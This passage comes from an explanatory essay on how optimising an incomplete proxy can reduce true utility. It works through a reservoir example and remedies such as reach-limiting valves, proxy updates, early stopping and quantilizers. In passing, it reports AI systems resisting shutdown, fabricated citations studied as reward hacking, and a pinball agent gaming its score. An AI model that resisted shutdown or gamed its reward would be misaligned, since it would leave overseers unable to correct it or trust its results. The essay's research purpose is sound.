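Optimisation pressure has to stay the same while reach varies. Suppose the manager draws nine plans at random, with transfers spread evenly between zero and the most the valve allows, and picks the one that sends the most water to the fields. On average it uses 90% of its reach, whatever that reach is. With 99 plans it would use 99%. If researchers gave the manager more plans whenever they opened the valve further, they couldn't separate the effect of reach from the effect of optimisation pressure.

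Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can carry arbitrarily little information about the true objective and still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. They model the constraint with a parameter that they interpret as optimisation pressure, so an experiment that varied this parameter would not test reach.

The valve should refuse transfers rather than subtract points for them, since a penalty would change the proxy. The plan should also fix the length of training and the main outcome. For a claim about net harm, that outcome should be true utility at the end minus true utility at the start, not the drop from its peak.

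### Deciding what would count against the claim

A registered plan is of little use if no result could count against the thesis. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a draft plan with this fault. The study compared the effect of telling a language model that citations were expected with that of asking for a longer answer. Under the draft, a positive difference would confirm the thesis, no difference would leave it open, and a negative difference would be evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking. The paper reports that under the final plan, a difference of −5 percentage points or lower would instead defeat the claim about citations.

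In the reservoir, the break-even point is a natural threshold. When the fields start dry and the manager's reach is 1.4, the manager causes a net loss under concave utility only if it moves more than 1 unit, about 71% of what it could move. Under the plan, 15 or more of 20 training runs above this threshold might count as support, 5 or fewer as evidence against, and 6 to 14 as inconclusive. If each run were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, the chance of at least 15 falling above it would be about 2%.

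Averaging the transfers would be a mistake. If half the runs moved 0.6 units and half moved 1.4, a town with logarithmic utility would lose 0.55 on average, because the losses in the second group are much larger than the gains in the first. The average transfer would be 1, which would wrongly suggest that the town breaks even.

### What such a test could discover

Most of this design only confirms arithmetic, because the formula gives the change in true utility once the amount of water moved is known. A thousand runs would just check the code. An optimiser that responds only to the fields' supply behaves the same whatever the taps' water is worth, so the researchers could score the same runs under all five utility functions. But how reach and curvature combine would still follow from calculation.

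The open question is how much of its reach a real optimiser uses. It might go straight to the limit, stop early because it has found an easier way to raise the proxy, or fail to learn its task, as most of Metoyer's agents did when resets were free. Researchers should state in advance how they will treat runs in which the proxy never rose, and should report the results with and without those runs. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) found that language-model agents with permission to interfere with another agent's work never did so unless the researchers explicitly listed that option, which is another reason to record available and used reach separately.

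With language models, curvature could also affect behaviour. A model that knows the taps supply drinking water may avoid reducing their flow even if nobody scores it, and may be more willing to drain an ornamental fountain. Researchers would then need separate runs for each use of the water. A difference in behaviour between those runs would be a finding about the model, since the proxy gives it no reason to distinguish the two uses.

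Han and Kim's question-answering task could provide a more realistic version. Researchers would ask for an exact answer and a short explanation within a fixed total response limit, and score only the answer. In each condition, they would reserve a different minimum number of tokens for the explanation. With a smaller reserve, the optimiser has more reach because it can move more tokens from the explanation to reasoning.

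People who didn't know which condition a response came from would rate how useful its explanation was. The shape of true utility would then be measured instead of assumed. It might be concave, if the first sentence of an explanation helps more than the fifth, or convex at low levels, if half an explanation is no better than none.

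## Ways to limit the loss, and what each assumes

The valve that guarantees the taps a minimum supply would also be useful outside an experiment. It limits the manager's reach, so it protects the town even from a perfect optimiser of the wrong proxy. Other remedies update the proxy as conditions change, or limit how hard the optimiser searches. All of them require some knowledge that a principal with an incomplete proxy may not have.

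### Holding the unmeasured attributes constant

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study reduces the robot's reach over unmeasured attributes to zero by requiring it to keep them at their starting values. The proxy must also score the measured attributes exactly as true utility does when the unmeasured ones have those values. By Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can produce, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This follows by direct substitution and holds however hard the robot searches.

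The restriction can block substantial gains. If the fields start with 0.5 units of water and the taps with 1.5, a town with logarithmic utility would gain 0.288 from moving half a unit to the fields. With the taps fixed at 1.5 and no spare water, the manager cannot give the fields any more. A valve that let the taps fall to 1 but no lower would allow the whole gain, but the town would have to know how it values tap water to choose that setting.

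Protecting what nobody has listed is harder still. The valve protects the taps because an engineer thought of them, but it does nothing for the fish in the reservoir. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it's difficult to shield "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". One proposal they cite, by Armstrong and Levinstein, heavily penalises the AI for making the world's likely states differ from what they would have been without it. This requires no list, only a measure of difference. A measure that counted litres would give drinking water no more weight than fountain water, and would also penalise the changes the town wants.

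People can sometimes protect an attribute without measuring it. A separate pipe can protect the supply to the taps without a gauge, and a grant that can only be spent on the roof protects the roof even if nobody inspects it. The principal has to know that the attribute exists and what the optimiser might take from it, but not its current value. Limiting reach therefore seems best suited to things that people can name but can't measure well.

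### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a human who checks on the robot at regular intervals. At each check, the human sees everything that has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because the robot might do vast damage before the first check. The best guaranteed gain is zero, which the human gets by switching the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

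They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it moves to a state only if no feasible alternative has at least as high a proxy score while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one strictly closer. From 0.5 units for the fields and 1.5 for the taps, an efficient manager could move to 0.7 and 1.3. Efficiency rules out a move to 0.7 and 1.2, which would waste a tenth of a unit, but it still allows harmful trades.

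Theorem 3 is the earlier result that such a robot raises true utility near its starting state if its proxy contains the most sensitive attributes. This is because the gain from moving resources is proportional to the distance moved, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance. Proposition 4 applies this result repeatedly, so true utility keeps rising if the human updates the proxy before the robot leaves each safe neighbourhood.

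In the reservoir example with logarithmic utility, moving water to the fields helps as long as the amount moved is smaller than the difference between the two supplies. The difference starts at 1 unit. If the manager moves 0.4 units between checks, the difference is 0.2 after the first period, and a second full period would undo nearly a third of the gain. As the town approaches the best split, it has to check more often or slow the manager down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this condition as a limit on how quickly the robot changes the world compared with how quickly people can react.

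The process can also stall before it reaches the best state. If two attributes tie for the highest sensitivity and the proxy has room for only one, an efficient robot might raise that one by lowering the other. The method in Proposition 5 avoids this by combining both remedies. At each step the proxy contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else constant. If utility is concave and the cost function is convex, true utility converges to its highest feasible value.

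Suppose the town also has fountains, and divides three units of water between three uses that it values equally, again with logarithmic utility:

| | Fields | Taps | Fountains | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.734 |
| After a proxy of fields and fountains | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.146 |
| After a proxy of taps and fountains | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.028 |
| Best split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

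At first, the fields are the most sensitive and the fountains the least. The town tells the manager to maximise the sum of the logarithms for the fields and fountains without changing the taps' supply, so the manager splits 2.4 units evenly between them. The taps are now the shortest of water, so the next proxy covers the taps and the fountains. These two steps remove about 96% of the original shortfall. But if the manager could change the fields' supply during the second step, it would eventually take all their water, and true utility would fall without limit.

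Neth objects that this remedy requires the measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so someone must be able to measure all of them, and ranking them by sensitivity also requires information about true utility. If all that is available, Neth writes, "it's not clear why we should use proxies at all". The objection seems decisive for attributes that nobody can measure, but it is weaker where measurement is possible but expensive. A town with one survey team could measure two uses closely each month and use complaints to judge roughly which use was shortest.

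Other alternatives to a fixed proxy have similar problems. An optimiser that pursues several proxies at once will still neglect whatever none of them measures. Neth also considers doing without an explicit utility function and requiring only consistent preferences, for example that anyone who prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ also prefers $a$ to $c$. Standard theorems show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it maximised some utility function. A manager who cares only about the fields can easily have consistent preferences and still neglect everything else.

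Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system should keep learning what people want while it acts, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem about catastrophe covers only proxies that designers fix in advance, so it doesn't rule out this approach. They leave open when such learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Stopping early

An optimiser can also stop while the proxy and true reward still rise together. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this that doesn't require anyone to observe true reward. The trainer does need an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and true reward, treated as directions through the space of possible behaviour. If the agent is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its direction could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from true reward. True reward may start to fall once that sum exceeds 90°, so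 the agent should stop when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

The left side is how fast the proxy rises per unit of movement, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. The trainer can calculate it from the proxy alone.

The cleaning robot from the earlier example illustrates the rule. Sweeping is worth 1 and mopping 2, the proxy swaps these values, and the angle between the two reward functions is 60°, so $\sin\theta$ is about 0.87. While the robot replaces idling with sweeping, it moves straight along the proxy and $\cos\varphi$ is 1. When it runs out of idle time and has to replace mopping instead, $\cos\varphi$ drops to 0.5. The rule stops it there, at its peak true reward of 1.33. A trainer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25° would have let it continue until its true reward fell to 1, the same result as having no rule.

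The rule is pessimistic, because it stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall. A limit of 60° would have stopped the robot at 1.67 out of a possible 2 even if its proxy had been exactly right. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Only about a fifth of those experiments had shown a decline without the rule, so it makes sense mainly where a decline would be serious.

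It also depends on a good estimate of $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing this estimate on the amount of training data or on expert judgements of true reward. Expert judgements could reveal a missing attribute if the experts know to look for it, but more data of the kind that omitted the attribute would not.

Neth describes a simpler rule called "chill optimization": raise the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The principal has to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but not by how much. The rule can't guarantee an improvement, since true utility might fall from the start, but it should keep the loss small if the principal notices quickly.

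Neth points out that the effects may be delayed, which can make the rule useless. Suppose the manager moves 0.1 units a month to the fields, starting again from 0.5 and 1.5. True utility peaks after five months and first falls in the sixth. The result depends on how late the town learns about each month's true utility:

| Delay | Water moved before the town stops | Change in true utility |
|---|---|---|
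| None | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| 3 months | 0.9 | +0.11 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | −0.39 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | −1.37 |

A valve that reserved half a unit for the taps would cap the transfer at 1 unit, and the town would break even in the last two cases. Even a roughly set limit on reach is valuable to a principal who finds out about losses late.

A town that gets information promptly may still misread it. It could stop a manager who was doing good because of a drought, or overlook the harm a manager was doing because the year was wet. Neth adds that institutions sometimes have legal reasons to go on optimising a failing proxy, and that AI systems may resist being switched off. There is some evidence that language models do this, though it's unclear how much of it is role-play. Neth still considers this problem more tractable than building the best proxy for every state.

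### Choosing at random from the best options

An optimiser can choose at random among good options instead of stopping early. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws one action at random from that fraction.

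The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If an action drawn from the base distribution causes an expected harm of $k$ that the proxy doesn't measure, the quantilizer causes at most $k/q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives examples in which drawing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundred times. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily bad but never good.

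Suppose the reservoir starts with one unit for each use, and utility is isoelastic with $e = 2$. The base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 999 do no harm, and one sends nearly all the tap water to the fields, which gives it the highest proxy score. The expected harm depends on how much that plan leaves in the taps:

| Left in the taps | Random plan | Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | Maximiser |
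|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 98.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer picks from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the harmful one in every row, but the amount of harm differs between rows. Quantilizing makes the manager less likely to use its full reach but doesn't reduce that reach. When the rare plan leaves only 0.0001 units, this quantilizer's expected harm is 100, compared with 8.5 for a maximiser behind a valve that reserves 0.1 units for the taps. If the plan could empty the taps completely, $k$ would be infinite and the bound would provide no guarantee.

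It's also hard to know $k$. Someone who watched 1,000 human decisions would have a 99.9% chance of never seeing an action that people take once in a million decisions, though that action might account for most of the expected harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same difficulty in its questions about where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its error. The paper warns that adjusting the risk level can seem to improve performance while the danger grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

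Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Suppose a disaster takes three particular choices in a row, each of which a person would make 1% of the time, so its base probability is one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that treats each decision separately could make each choice 10% of the time. That would raise the probability of disaster to one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase, compared with at most tenfold for a single decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm for them, but assumes that costs are independent.

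Adding a bonus to the proxy for common actions does not give the same protection. The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains that an optimiser of the combined score still tends to settle on one action, which might be the one with the unmeasured harm.

Carey shows that a quantilizer isn't always the safest choice. If unmeasured harm can't exceed a limit $c$ but unmeasured benefit can be any size, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base distribution or maximising the proxy. The maximiser's true score is at most $c$ below its proxy score. So where a floor or a valve keeps the possible harm small, a quantilizer may give up proxy gains for little extra safety. If harm and benefit are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

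Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. One was a pinball game in which an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a failure. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three environments, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them. Their clearest success was in the third, where the true goal was to keep a simulated robot hopping forward and the proxy rewarded leaning. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. These results are good evidence against maximising such proxies, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

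### Constraining an agent's capabilities

Marklund and colleagues show that, however tight the limit on how much information a proxy can carry about true reward, some proxy within that limit lets a sufficiently constrained agent beat the status quo. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The agent starts with a distribution that picks at random among the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then chooses the distribution that maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution. A larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by $e^{\lambda \hat f}$, where $\hat f$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

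In the proof, as $\lambda$ rises slightly above zero, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. Marklund and colleagues choose a proxy made of a small fraction of true reward plus independent noise, which makes this covariance positive, so a small enough positive $\lambda$ must raise expected true reward. They assume finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. If the policies were all equally good, choosing between them would gain nothing.

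The theorem doesn't specify the size of the gain, which may be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. The proxy for each is 1% of its true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, expected true reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.50025. Even a perfect maximiser of this proxy would reach only 0.503. The theorem also doesn't establish how much pressure is safe, so a designer would have to find out by experiment, facing the same delays and misleading signals as the town.

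It also shows only that a useful crude proxy exists, not that any particular one is useful. A proxy that omits an attribute can have negative covariance with true reward. For example, if the fields already have 1.5 units and the taps 0.5, and the manager chooses among small transfers in either direction, any $\lambda$ above zero makes the town worse off on average. Something similar may have happened to the legal model whose accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints.

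Although Marklund and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as optimisation pressure, their constraint can also restrict the agent's options. A policy outside the starting set has zero probability at every value of $\lambda$. If every disastrous policy lies outside the set, the agent can't choose one however hard it optimises. But they expect that all policies will often look equally good to someone with no information. The starting set then includes the disastrous policies, and the only protection against them is that the agent doesn't optimise hard enough to favour them.
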